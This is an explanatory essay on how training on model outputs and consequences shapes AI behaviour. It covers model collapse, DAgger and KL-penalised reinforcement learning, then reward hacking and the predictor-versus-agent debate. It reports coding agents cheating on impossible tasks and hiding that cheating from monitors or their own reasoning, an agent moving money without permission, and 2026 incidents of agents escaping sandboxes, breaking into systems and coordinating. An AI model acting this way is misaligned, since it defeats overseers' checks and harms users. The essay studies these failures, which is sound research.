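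### When models write the next corpus

Later corpora also contain text that AI systems wrote. Marks and colleagues expect that if developers did nothing to shape an assistant's emotional language, it would largely imitate the emotional expressions common in its training text, especially those of earlier assistants. A trait that one generation acquired by accident could pass to the next this way.

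In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that when each generation of a model learns from the previous generation's output, rare content disappears first, and the output eventually bears little resemblance to the original data. They called this model collapse. Sampling alone can cause it. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a fact, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes a thousand documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none mentions the fact, in which case it is permanently lost. After ten such generations, the chance that it has been lost is about 84%.

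Here again f(p) = p, because the expected frequency in the new data is the one the old model learned, so nothing corrects chance errors. But this calculation assumes that each generation discards all earlier data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed, also in 2024, that models can avoid collapse if each generation's output is added to the original data instead of replacing it. If every batch is the same size, the error variance of an estimated frequency then never exceeds 1.65 times that of the first model, however many generations follow.

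A steady supply of new human text also helps. If people write a tenth of each batch, each round shrinks earlier errors to 90% of their size. Each round also adds new sampling error, but the total variance levels off at 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, times the variance from a single batch.

Some systems are now designed to produce their own training data. In these self-evolving systems, the current model helps generate and select the examples for its next update. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats this as performative prediction, with D(θ) as the data that a system with parameters θ produces for itself.

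Filtering can shift the data in the same direction every round. If a filter keeps 60% of the answers that flatter the user and 50% of those that don't, each round of filtering and training multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.2. Flattery would then rise from 10% of a system's answers to 41% after ten rounds.

Gao and colleagues study the uncertainty about where such a process will settle. They split the error after each round into sampling error from the latest batch and error inherited from earlier models through the data they produced. An ordinary confidence interval accounts only for the sampling error. After many rounds, a nominal 95% interval still contains the stable value about 94% of the time if a quarter of each error carries over to the next round, but only about 61% of the time if nine tenths carries over.

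They make small changes to the deployed model, use the results to estimate how strongly the data respond to the model, and correct the interval accordingly. They tested this method on simulated data, on a partly simulated study of schoolchildren, and on a language-model system with a router, a component that determines which responses the system samples and so what it learns from next. In these tests, ordinary intervals could miss the stable point far more often than they should, even when they were accurate about the best model for the latest batch. Like the original guarantee that retraining settles down, the proofs require a smooth and strongly convex loss, so they suit a small component such as a router better than an entire language model.

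## What training on consequences repairs and what it adds

Training a model on its own behaviour and the consequences of that behaviour can reduce most of the failures described so far. The main methods all adjust the same parameters, but they differ in who generates the text, what the score measures and what each update makes more likely.

| Method | Who acts during training | What the score measures | What becomes more likely |
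|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The expert | Match with the expert's next action | The expert's action |
| DAgger | The learner, sometimes the expert | Match with what the expert would do in that situation | The expert's correction |
| Preference training | The model | Predicted human approval of the answer | Answers that score above average |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | The model, often with tools | Whether the result passes a check | Attempts that score above average |

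### Corrections from an expert

The oldest of these remedies is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In the first round, the expert performs the task and the learner trains on the record. In later rounds, the learner performs the task and the expert gives the right action for every situation the learner reaches. The algorithm adds these corrections to the earlier data and retrains the learner on all of it.

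Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart that strays too far falls off. A learner trained only on a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the learner almost never fell after five rounds of about 1,000 examples each, and never after fifteen. In another test, a program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess for the previous letter as a clue. The program identified 83.6% of letters when it was trained with the correct previous letter, as in teacher forcing, and 85.5% when it was trained with DAgger.

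DAgger's guarantee limits the extra cost over T steps to roughly uTε. Here ε is how often the learner disagrees with the expert in situations the learner reaches, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the cost grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than its square. If a mistake can't be undone, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file, u may grow with T, and the guarantee is then no better than the one for imitation.

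### Approval and automatic checks

Preference training replaces the expert with a judge. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a person says which is better. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It usually gives each answer a score r and puts the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

When one response scores 1 point higher than another, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that it will be preferred. The reward model is an ordinary predictor, trained on choices it can't affect. By contrast, training makes the language model more likely to write whatever the reward model scores highly.

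Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the judge with a program. If two of eight attempts at a coding task pass the tests, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing one an advantage of −0.25. The update raises or lowers the probability of every token in an attempt according to that attempt's advantage.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, show that imitation and reinforcement learning can share one formula. Both adjust the parameters to increase the average of

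w(s, a) × log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability the model gives to action a in situation s. In imitation, the situations and actions come from the expert, and the weight w is always 1. In reinforcement learning they come from the model, and w is the advantage. The log loss of pretraining is still there, but the result of an action now decides how much that action counts, and in which direction.

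### Imitation and on-policy training compared

Li and colleagues also compared the methods on software repairs. The learners were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the expert was a 30-billion-parameter coding model from the same family. Their version of DAgger chose randomly at each turn whether to carry out the learner's action or the expert's, and it chose the expert's less often as training went on. They also tested on-policy distillation, in which the learner takes every action and training moves its probabilities closer to the expert's. The table shows the percentage of 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

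| Training on repair tasks | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Imitation of the expert's successful sessions | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Learner starts, expert finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger-style mixture | 27.3 | 29.8 |

For the larger model, DAgger's lead over imitation is about twice its standard error if the two results are treated as independent. Its lead over distillation is slightly more than one standard error, so the ranking of those two methods is less certain.

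The poor result for reinforcement learning is weak evidence about the method in general, because the method was given 293 tasks while the others had 2,338 available. Reinforcement learning also depends on a model that sometimes succeeds, and the 8B model began by solving only 2% of a held-out set of similar tasks. If every task were that hard, 85% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, and the model would learn nothing from comparing the attempts in those groups. Li and colleagues used tasks of moderate difficulty to reduce this problem. For the same reason, developers usually begin with imitation and turn to reinforcement learning once the model can finish some tasks.

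The experiment also supports the explanation for why imitation falls short. Li and colleagues measured how far the 4B learner's token probabilities were from the expert's in situations the learner itself had reached. Under imitation, the gap fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) found a related pattern, in which the mismatch with the expert's data grew over the course of a single session.

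### What the consequences teach

All the on-policy methods let a model practise continuing from its own mistakes. This is probably one reason Sinha and colleagues found that thinking models did not self-condition in the running-sum task. Retraining on results also removes the pessimism about later moves. In the three-cards game, for example, each round of retraining doubled the odds of the best opening. Luck matters less too, because an action's losses now count against it.

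Expert corrections alone don't fully fix self-delusion. Suppose the player in prize-or-frog may look inside one box before choosing. An expert who already knows where the prize is never looks, so neither imitating the expert nor training on the expert's corrections under DAgger will teach a model to look. Reinforcement learning can teach it to look, because attempts that begin with a look always win and the others win half the time. A coding agent could learn in the same way to run a test before declaring a repair finished.

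Douglas and colleagues point out that these failures also limit what an agent can do, and suggest that developers might sometimes keep them on purpose to supervise powerful models. Training on consequences removes those limits, but unlike pretraining it also rewards influence, so it is not consequence-invariant. An answer that flatters the rater, or an action that tampers with the check, can now receive as much reward as a real solution.

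### Reinforcement learning as Bayesian conditioning

One reply is that reinforcement learning, as developers often practise it, is closer to prediction than it looks. Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley made this case in 2022 in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. A KL penalty charges the model for moving away from its original distribution. It uses the same sum that measured the cost of a misreported forecast under the log loss. If π₀ is the original model, π the new one and r(x) the reward for text x, training maximises

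J(π) = E[r(x)] − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model is

π*(x) = π₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which then becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*).

The first term is fixed and the second is zero only when π equals π*. This solution has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and e^(r/β) as the likelihood. Success conditioning had the same form, with the chance of success in place of e^(r/β). The penalty keeps the new model a reweighted version of the original, so it can't produce any text to which the original gave zero probability. Without the penalty, the best model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, however unnatural.

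The formula is exact, but how reassuring it is depends on β. Suppose the original model gives a confident answer and a hedged one equally often, and raters prefer the confident one 60% of the time. With β at 1, the trained model gives the confident answer 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds of a confident answer become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, or 98% of the time. That update would be reasonable if ten independent raters had all chosen the confident answer, but here training has counted one mild preference ten times. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that raters tend to prefer confident answers that complete the task, and that an agent trained on their approval learns to go ahead even when the conditions for doing so safely are not met.

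The result also depends heavily on which model the penalty measures distance from. In Li and colleagues' framework, the penalty is optional and serves to constrain the update. If each round penalises distance from the previous round's model instead of the pretrained one, the evidence accumulates, and k rounds with the same rewards give the same result as one round with β divided by k. For example, ten rounds with β at 1 are equivalent to one round with β at 0.1.

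For agents, the equivalence between penalised reinforcement learning and conditioning also fails because chance events outside the model's control affect the reward. Take the earlier choice between a safe payment of 5 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.3, with both equally likely at first and β at 1. Conditioning whole recorded episodes on their reward gives the gamble a weight of 0.3 × e¹⁰ + 0.7, against e⁵ for the safe option. Most of the gamble's weight comes from the lucky episodes, and the conditioned model gambles 98% of the time. Penalised reinforcement learning averages the gamble's payment first, which gives weights of e³ and e⁵, so the model gambles only 12% of the time and usually takes the safe option, which pays more on average.

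A more basic limit is that the formula conditions on whatever earned the reward, which may be a grader's mistake or a change in a user's opinion. This is still conditioning in the mathematical sense, but because it conditions on the consequences of the text, it can favour text that causes those consequences.

### When the penalty depends on being caught

Developers try to prevent this by penalising misconduct. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that is rewarded for completing a mission and penalised when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. If breaking a rule yields more reward on average, even after penalties, training can favour an agent that treats the rule as an obstacle. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to coding agents that receive no reward for an attempt if a monitor detects cheating.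 An agent that writes code to fit the specific tests, or leaves its intention out of its reasoning, is rarely detected, so it usually keeps its reward.

The penalised formula shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a coding task is impossible to solve honestly. The original model admits this 60% of the time, cheats openly 39% of the time and cheats covertly 1% of the time. The monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 10% of covert cheating, and undetected cheating earns a reward of 1. The average reward is then 0 for admitting the task is impossible, 0.1 for cheating openly and 0.9 for cheating covertly.

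| Model | Admits failure | Cheats openly | Cheats covertly | All cheating | Cheating the monitor detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 39% | 1% | 40% | 35% |
| Trained with β = 1 | 57% | 41% | 2% | 43% | 37% |
| Trained with β = 0.2 | 28% | 30% | 42% | 72% | 31% |
| Trained with β = 0.1 | 1% | 1% | 98% | 99% | 11% |

When the penalty for leaving the original distribution is weakest, detected cheating falls by more than two thirds, even though the model comes to cheat on almost every attempt. *Fixed or just hidden?* notes that the monitor used in training shows a decline whether the cheating has stopped or become harder to detect.

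One remedy in that paper is to penalise detected cheating and reward an honest report that the task can't be done. In the example, without a penalty, an honest report would have to earn more than 0.9 to beat covert cheating. With a penalty of 5 for each detected cheat, covert cheating would average 0.4, and a reward of 0.5 for honesty would be enough. The developer would still have to check some of these reports, or the agent could collect the reward by calling solvable tasks impossible.

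A better monitor helps, but Baum argues that further training can make the agent better at evading it. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) concludes that training can favour agents that follow a rule only where someone would notice a violation. A preference for simple solutions might favour a simpler agent that follows the rule everywhere, but pretrained models can already often tell when they are being tested, so a conditional agent has little extra to learn. Trainers can raise the penalty for violations they see, but they can't set penalties for situations whose stakes never arise in training.

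In October 2026, Google estimated the effect of training on a model's written reasoning by analysing an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. The frequency of words associated with cheating fell by 61%, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheats that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives these measurements, and Cheng (2026) quotes them in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

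These figures measure different things. If the signs of cheating in the solutions track the number of cheats, unmentioned cheats became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a much larger improvement than 10%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model mentioned cheating about as often throughout. Direct pressure on the reasoning is therefore the most likely reason more cheats went unmentioned, though the comparison involved a single small run.

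### Steering without a change to the model

A feedback loop can select for results even when a model's parameters stay fixed. Suppose a tenth of the model's drafts for a social media post are inflammatory, and inflammatory posts always attract the most attention. A scaffold that generates eight drafts and keeps the most popular will publish an inflammatory one 57% of the time.

Alexander Pan and colleagues called this in-context reward hacking in 2024. In one of their experiments, a model repeatedly revised posts to make them more engaging, with its earlier attempts in the context. It succeeded, but the posts also became more toxic. In another, agents sometimes got around errors from simulated tools by breaking a constraint. An agent that lacked the money to pay a bill, for example, might transfer some from another account without permission. Testing a model only once on each question would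 miss this behaviour, because the error message that prompts it appears only after the agent has acted.

Persistence also selects for cheating. If an honest repair is impossible and each new attempt has a 5% chance of being a cheat that passes the tests, an agent that keeps trying has a 64% chance of cheating successfully within twenty attempts. Since no honest repair exists, every session that passes the tests does so by cheating.

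Anthropic has tested newer models on tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's results, gives the following rates of cheating.

| Test | Instruction against cheating | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Yes | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | No | 24.0% | 13.3% |
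| Using a computer's graphical interface | Yes | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less. It also responded better to the instruction, which had made the older model cheat more often on the computer tasks. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. These results don't separate the effect of feedback within a session from habits the models learned in training. Separating the two would require running the same model on the same task with and without the error messages.

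### Two explanations for the agent incidents of 2026

During 2026, agents from leading AI companies escaped their test environments, broke into outside computer systems and tried to avoid detection. Some coordinated with one another. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published that September, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio attributes this behaviour to how developers train such systems. He argues that reinforcement learning produces systems that act as if rewards were still coming, even after training has ended. They search, approximately, for the actions most likely to achieve a goal. Staying in operation, gaining control and working with other agents help with almost any goal, so systems can do these things even though nobody asked them to.

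Bengio also attributes the misconduct partly to imitation, because people wrote the training text in pursuit of their own goals, and self-preservation is a common theme in it. But the main prediction is based on reward. Larger models trained for longer are better at finding ways to get reward, so misconduct could become more severe as models improve, unless developers change how they train them.

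The economist Daron Acemoglu also thinks that reinforcement learning optimizes imperfect measures of success, but he explains the damage differently. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), he argues that companies retrain a whole language model for each new task, which may distort its behaviour elsewhere in unforeseeable ways. He argues that agents joined in one of the break-ins because their peers were doing it. This is closer to a predictor's failure than to a plan, since a context full of misconduct makes more misconduct a likely continuation. He recommends confining models to clearly defined fields and using simpler measures that are harder to game.

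Both explanations could be partly right, but they imply different results. If agents mainly copy their peers, the same agent should behave much better when it works alone. If reward is the main cause, misconduct should increase with the amount of reinforcement learning, even in an agent with no peers to copy. The decline in cheating among newer models counts against a simple version of Bengio's prediction, in which more capable models always misbehave more. But it doesn't settle the matter, because the prediction also concerns how severe the misconduct is, and measured cheating can fall because models hide it.

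Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI developed a test of whether reinforcement learning moves a model's preferences towards its grader's. The test uses invented documents to teach the model what its grader likes and what another authority, such as the user or the law, likes. They apply it to versions of the model saved at different points in reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this training, and did not find the effect. This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks always makes a model care about its grader, though Olmo 3's training may differ greatly from that of the agents in the incidents.

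A model could also learn to cheat because training reinforced cheating, without having any goal involving the grader. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Applying this method to the training of the agents involved could help show whether rewards had favoured the misconduct or the agents had picked it up from the text around them.

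## The argument that predictors are safer than optimizers

Bengio argues that rewarding results makes agents dangerous. If he is right, a system trained only to predict should be safer. People who defend this conclusion argue that a predictor has no preference about how events turn out. They also argue that its training scores one answer at a time, so it doesn't reward plans that span several answers. Finally, they argue that a system can model how agents behave without being one, as a detective can understand how burglars work without being a burglar.

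### Tools, oracles and disinterested scientists

The best-known early version of the argument comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 he criticised the Singularity Institute, an AI risk research group later renamed MIRI, for assuming that any advanced AI would be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument. In his terms, a tool uses a fixed set of data to calculate which action would maximise some quantity, then displays that action with its likely effects and the alternatives. An agent makes the same calculation but executes the action. Google Maps is a tool because it scores routes and shows the best one, and a driver who dislikes that route can ask for another. It has no goal that it could advance by tricking the driver. Karnofsky expected even very capable AI to work this way by default, since nearly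 all software did.

Karnofsky contrasted tools with the oracles that other writers had discussed. Those writers pictured an oracle as either a dangerous agent locked in a box or an agent designed to want to answer helpfully. Both kinds have goals. According to Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Nick Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or simplify the world to make it easier to predict. Karnofsky's tool was supposed to avoid this by having no goal.

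But a tool of this kind also picks the action with the best predicted result. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) shows the danger with an example from earlier work. An operator wants to keep a diamond in a vault and uses a model that forecasts what a security camera will show. The forecast looks the same whether the diamond is safe or a thief has taken it and put a screen in front of the camera. A program that searches for the plan with the best-looking forecast may choose one that fools the camera. A person might approve that plan even if every forecast were accurate and no part of the system intended to deceive.

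Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the fullest current version of the claim in *The Scientist AI*. They work at LawZero, a research organisation that is trying to build a predictor with no goals of its own. They say agency depends on affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (favouring one outcome over another when all else is equal) and intelligence. Each is a matter of degree, and they argue that removing any one of them greatly reduces the risk. LawZero's design keeps the intelligence and limits the other two. It is modelled on an idealised theoretical scientist who wants only to understand. Its predictions, like those of the laws of physics, are meant to be the same whoever the outcome affects.

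In this argument, a classifier trained with the ordinary log loss has no preferences, because it only learns from what it observes. Giving double weight to a particular class introduces a preference. Suppose an event happens 30% of the time and training counts the loss twice whenever it happens. The forecast that minimizes the weighted loss is then 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or about 46%, so the weighting has pulled the forecast away from the evidence.

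Both groups also want the predictor to be myopic, meaning that it gives the best forecast for the current question even if a worse one would make later questions easier. Hubinger and colleagues infer that pure predictors would never turn the world into a supercomputer to predict it better, "unless they are predicting an agent that would do that". This exception leaves a lot of room for harm, even apart from the separate problem that rewarding a predictor for accuracy can also reward it for steering events.

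### When a forecast is also an action

Writers on AI safety used to sort advanced systems into agents that pursue a goal on their own, genies that carry out an order and wait for the next, and oracles that answer questions. As Astral Codex Ten's *Janus simulators* explains, the 2022 essay *Simulators*, by a researcher who writes as janus, argued that language models like GPT are none of these. On this view, the model is a simulator, and the characters in its text are simulacra. The same model can produce a saint or a murderer, just as the same physical laws apply to both.

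Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain the idea with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it. The model doesn't choose one. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object. With eight equally likely objects left, the second reply would differ from the first seven times in eight. Shanahan and colleagues think characters work the same way, with a conversation narrowing the range of characters without settling on one. They add that a model with a hidden monologue could write down its choice and keep to it. Today's thinking models can do this.

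On this account, the simulator has no beliefs, goals or agency of its own, and a chatbot that threatens a user has not revealed a hidden self. This supports the claim that a predictor has no preferences, but it offers limited reassurance about safety, because a simulated email becomes a real one as soon as a program sends it. Shanahan and colleagues write that once role-play has real effects, the distinction between acting for oneself and playing a part begins to look "a little moot".

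Researchers also disagree about whether the network has aims of its own, apart from those of the characters it plays. Marks and colleagues describe two pictures. In one, the network has no such aims and is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs. In the other, it is a "masked shoggoth" (a monster from horror fiction), which plays the Assistant only to serve its own purposes. They are unsure how close current models come to the first picture, but some odd behaviour fits it well. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Post-training is unlikely to have rewarded such statements, which are what a predictor of human writing would produce. The statements suggest that much of the predictor survives post-training, but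 they don't rule out that post-training also added something else.

### What a request for excellent work implies

Hubinger and colleagues worry about a predictor that is too accurate. They consider asking it for research better than anyone has yet produced, such as a way to align AI with human intentions.

Their argument begins by treating a prompt as evidence that a certain text exists, from which the model infers what sort of author and circumstances would have produced it. A prompt that implies a better author can therefore get better work. In a small test, they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". It replied that there was no single solution, which is how an article with that title would probably go. When the title began with "ARC Technical Report", after a research group, the model produced what looked like a real attempt at a solution.

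Beyond some level of quality, however, the most likely author is an AI. An exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 probably came from human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. Given research too good for people to have written, a good predictor should likewise infer that an AI wrote it. An AI with harmful aims might publish impressive research to manipulate its readers. If the predictor attributes a text to such an AI, it would write its best guess at what that AI would say. It could do this without being superintelligent and without having seen text from such an AI. Its output would still be unsafe to rely on, just as advice would be from a person of ordinary ability who was trying hard to write what a malicious superintelligence would write.

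Bayes' rule shows how the risk depends on the request. Let a be the probability, in the model's estimation, that a malign AI already exists and would produce the requested text. Let h be the chance that people would produce it if there were no such AI. The probability that the malign AI is the author is then

a / (a + h(1 − a)).

The table takes a to be 1 in 10,000.

| Chance that people would produce the text | Probability that the malign AI wrote it |
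|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

This assumes that the AI, if it exists, is certain to produce what the prompt describes. To do that, it would have to know what users were going to ask. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is not fully realistic. If the AI succeeded only once in a hundred cases, the 50% in the table would fall to 1%.

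Several of their remedies try to keep h high. Users can ask for less, and stop making their prompts more ambitious once the answers stop improving. They can also divide a large problem into pieces that people could plausibly solve, and run the pieces separately. But if each run has an independent 1% chance of a dangerous author, a hundred runs have a 63% chance of including at least one. Users can't safely feed the results back in, either, because a prompt containing a year's worth of research that appeared overnight is itself unlikely.

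Other remedies are meant to lower a. A prompt could describe a world where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, or where a few safety researchers have survived a nuclear war and kept working. Such a prompt makes a future AI less likely but not an existing one, and an existing superintelligence might have faked the news reports. Training only on older text would lower the starting probability but exclude a lot of useful data. Developers could also remove all AI-written text from the corpus, hoping the model would learn never to predict an AI. But a few missed documents could defeat this, and a malign AI could get people to write for it.

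The remaining ideas have narrower uses. A prompt could describe a world where developers had built their AI by a safe method, but its writer would first need a good idea of what that method was. Restricting the output to computer-checkable proofs helps only when a formal check captures what people want. Users could ask the model how to prompt it safely, which is less ambitious than asking for a full solution, but they would still need to trust whoever the model was predicting. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that careful prompting can't safely obtain work beyond what some conceivable group of people could produce. Up to that limit, they considered careful prompting the safest known way to use a powerful model.

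Developers have mostly done the opposite. They usually train chatbots to answer as an AI, so the model doesn't have to infer from the quality of the work that the author is a machine. NVIDIA deliberately adds recorded agent sessions to its training text. The practical question is now what kind of AI the model predicts when it answers as one. Tice and colleagues' experiments suggest that, at least in small models, this depends partly on what the corpus says about AI. There is little evidence for the more specific worry that excellent work itself leads a model to predict an AI author. GPT-3.5 once ended an article on the future of AI by stating that "an AI writer" had written it, but the model had already been fine-tuned, which may have taught it to describe itself as an AI.

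### Goals from the surrounding program

A predictor can also stay neutral while the program around it pursues a goal. Suppose a scaffold queries a model for the probability that a project's tests will pass after each of three changes. The model gives 70% for a small repair, 60% for rewriting the module and 99% for deleting the failing tests. All three forecasts are unbiased, but if the scaffold always executes the change with the highest number, it deletes the tests. Karnofsky's tool could use the same model but would show the list to a programmer, who would reject that option.

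Fornasiere and colleagues concede that scaffolding, instruction tuning or reinforcement learning can easily make a language model goal-directed. A prompt can also supply a goal. The training text was written by people, who are agents, so a model that continues text as a person would will tend to pursue a goal set up in the prompt. Although the predictor has no preferences, the system that contains it may have them.

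Keeping the goal outside the model still has an advantage. A programmer can read the scaffold's rule and change it, for instance to reject any edit that touches the tests. If a model instead acquires its goal through reinforcement learning, nobody can yet determine that goal from its parameters. But the rule's usefulness depends on what it measures. A plan to put a screen in front of the security camera would still pass a rule that relied on that camera.

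### Why people buy agents

Even if tools are safer, people may not be content with them. Branwen argues that people want things done, and that advice is usually a substitute for that. Someone who needs to get somewhere would rather be driven than drive with excellent directions.

Human approval also takes up a larger share of the total time as AI gets faster. Suppose a tool takes 50 minutes to draft a change and a person takes 10 to check it. Dropping the check would save a sixth of the time. If the tool becomes a hundred times as fast, the whole job takes 10.5 minutes, and dropping the check would make it 21 times as fast. The person may also eventually have little to contribute. Branwen's example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers. At first the people chose most of the moves, but from around 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly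 decided games.

Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem, whereas a pure tool has to work with what it is given. In prize-or-frog, for example, reasoning about old games can't replace looking inside a box. Branwen adds that an agent can always restrict itself to answering questions, so the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, though he notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Because the argument is about performance, it gives no reason to think that the agent is as safe as the tool.

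Branwen's prediction about what companies would build has held up better than Karnofsky's. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer coding agents, and developers now use midtraining to prepare models for such work. As agents become able to finish tasks approaching a working week in length, people will also find it harder to approve every step. We can't tell from this what share of use or spending goes to agents, and many people still use the same models only to answer questions. The claim about intelligence has partial support, since training on consequences fixes several weaknesses of imitation, but developers still start by training models to predict.

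Market demand for AIs that act need not produce a single agent with a single goal. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected that studies of superintelligence usually assumed such a rational agent, an idealisation of a human decision-maker, and proposed thinking of general AI as a collection of services. Karnofsky had anticipated that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that security measures should be used to stop them. Neither the economic argument nor this reply shows that tools are as dangerous as agents. But if Branwen is right, developers who choose tools for their safety will be at a disadvantage against competitors who build agents.

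### How to tell a predictor from an agent

A predictor that imitates a deceptive AI may do as much damage as a real deceptive AI. In a follow-up post, *Agents vs predictors concrete differentiating factors*, Hubinger argues that the predictor would still be easier to deal with, because its behaviour depends on its predictions about the AI it is imitating. If it learned that most such AIs have some other goal, it would switch to that goal, whereas a real deceptive agent would keep its own.

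The post describes several differences between predictors and agents that researchers could look for. For example, they could tell a helpful assistant what most helpful AIs do in some situation. A predictor should change its behaviour more than an agent would, but the difference is only one of degree, since a truly helpful agent would also take the information as a hint about what helps.

Another test is a trap that gives the model a seemingly safe opportunity to misbehave. Suppose 99% of deceptive AIs would recognize the trap. A particular deceptive agent would then probably pass every time, however often researchers repeated the test. A predictor draws on the whole range of deceptive AIs, so about one sample in a hundred should misbehave and reveal the deception. In 500 fresh sessions, the chance of at least one such sample is more than 99%.

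The simplest test, which Hubinger credits to Jacob Pfau and Ethan Perez, is to fill a prompt with examples of the model behaving badly. An agent with good aims should still behave well, whereas a predictor should infer that it is predicting a bad agent and continue the bad behavior.

The evidence on whether models continue a bad start is mixed. A predictor would show both self-conditioning and contextual drag, but thinking removed only self-conditioning. Both experiments also used mistakes, and a plausible wrong draft could mislead an agent that was trying to succeed. A history of deliberate misconduct would be a better test, because the model could recognise the behaviour as wrong and would have no good reason to repeat it.

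Experiments on training text come closer to testing what a model believes about similar AIs. The fake documents about Claude's cheating had the effect we would expect on a predictor, although simple post-training removed most of it. Emergent misalignment also looks like an inference about a character. Agents that cheat on impossible tasks, however, behave as though they were pursuing a passing grade. That evidence is also ambiguous, because a predictor of programmers who cut corners would do the same, and the test on Olmo 3 found no sign that reinforcement learning had made the model care about its grader. These results suggest that current models are still largely predictors, and that post-training has made them less dependent on their context.

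Hubinger and colleagues proposed more direct tests. Researchers could ask a model what it would do if people wanted to shut it down, or whether it wants money, and compare its answers with people's, because a good predictor of people would also say it wants money. They could tell a model that they will run whatever experiment it predicts they will run next, and check whether it favours simple experiments with predictable results. If that preference disappears when they say they will ignore its answer, the model was probably taking its own influence into account. Researchers could also look for a prompt that makes a purely pretrained model do everything its post-trained version does. Finding one would suggest that post-training had only selected among things the predictor could already do. None of these tests can establish that a model is harmless, since a deceptive agent could give the same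 answers as a predictor.

### Safe as trained, as queried and as deployed

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "safe" for different things. The table separates them.

| Kind of safety | What it depends on | How a predictor can lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe as trained | Whether any update or selection rewarded the effects of an answer | Developers keep the version whose forecasts happened to steer events |
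| Safe as queried | Whom or what the prompt asks the model to predict | A user asks for work that only a dangerous AI would be likely to write |
| Safe as deployed | What programs and people do with the answer | A scaffold executes whichever plan has the best forecast |

Fornasiere and colleagues argue for myopic training as a way to make the trained model safer. They don't treat it as sufficient, and would also bar the public from asking how agents would behave, for example how an expert chemist would make LSD. Hubinger and colleagues assume a well-trained predictor and ask which queries are safe. Karnofsky distinguishes tools from agents by how they are deployed, since both perform the same calculation and differ only in what happens next.

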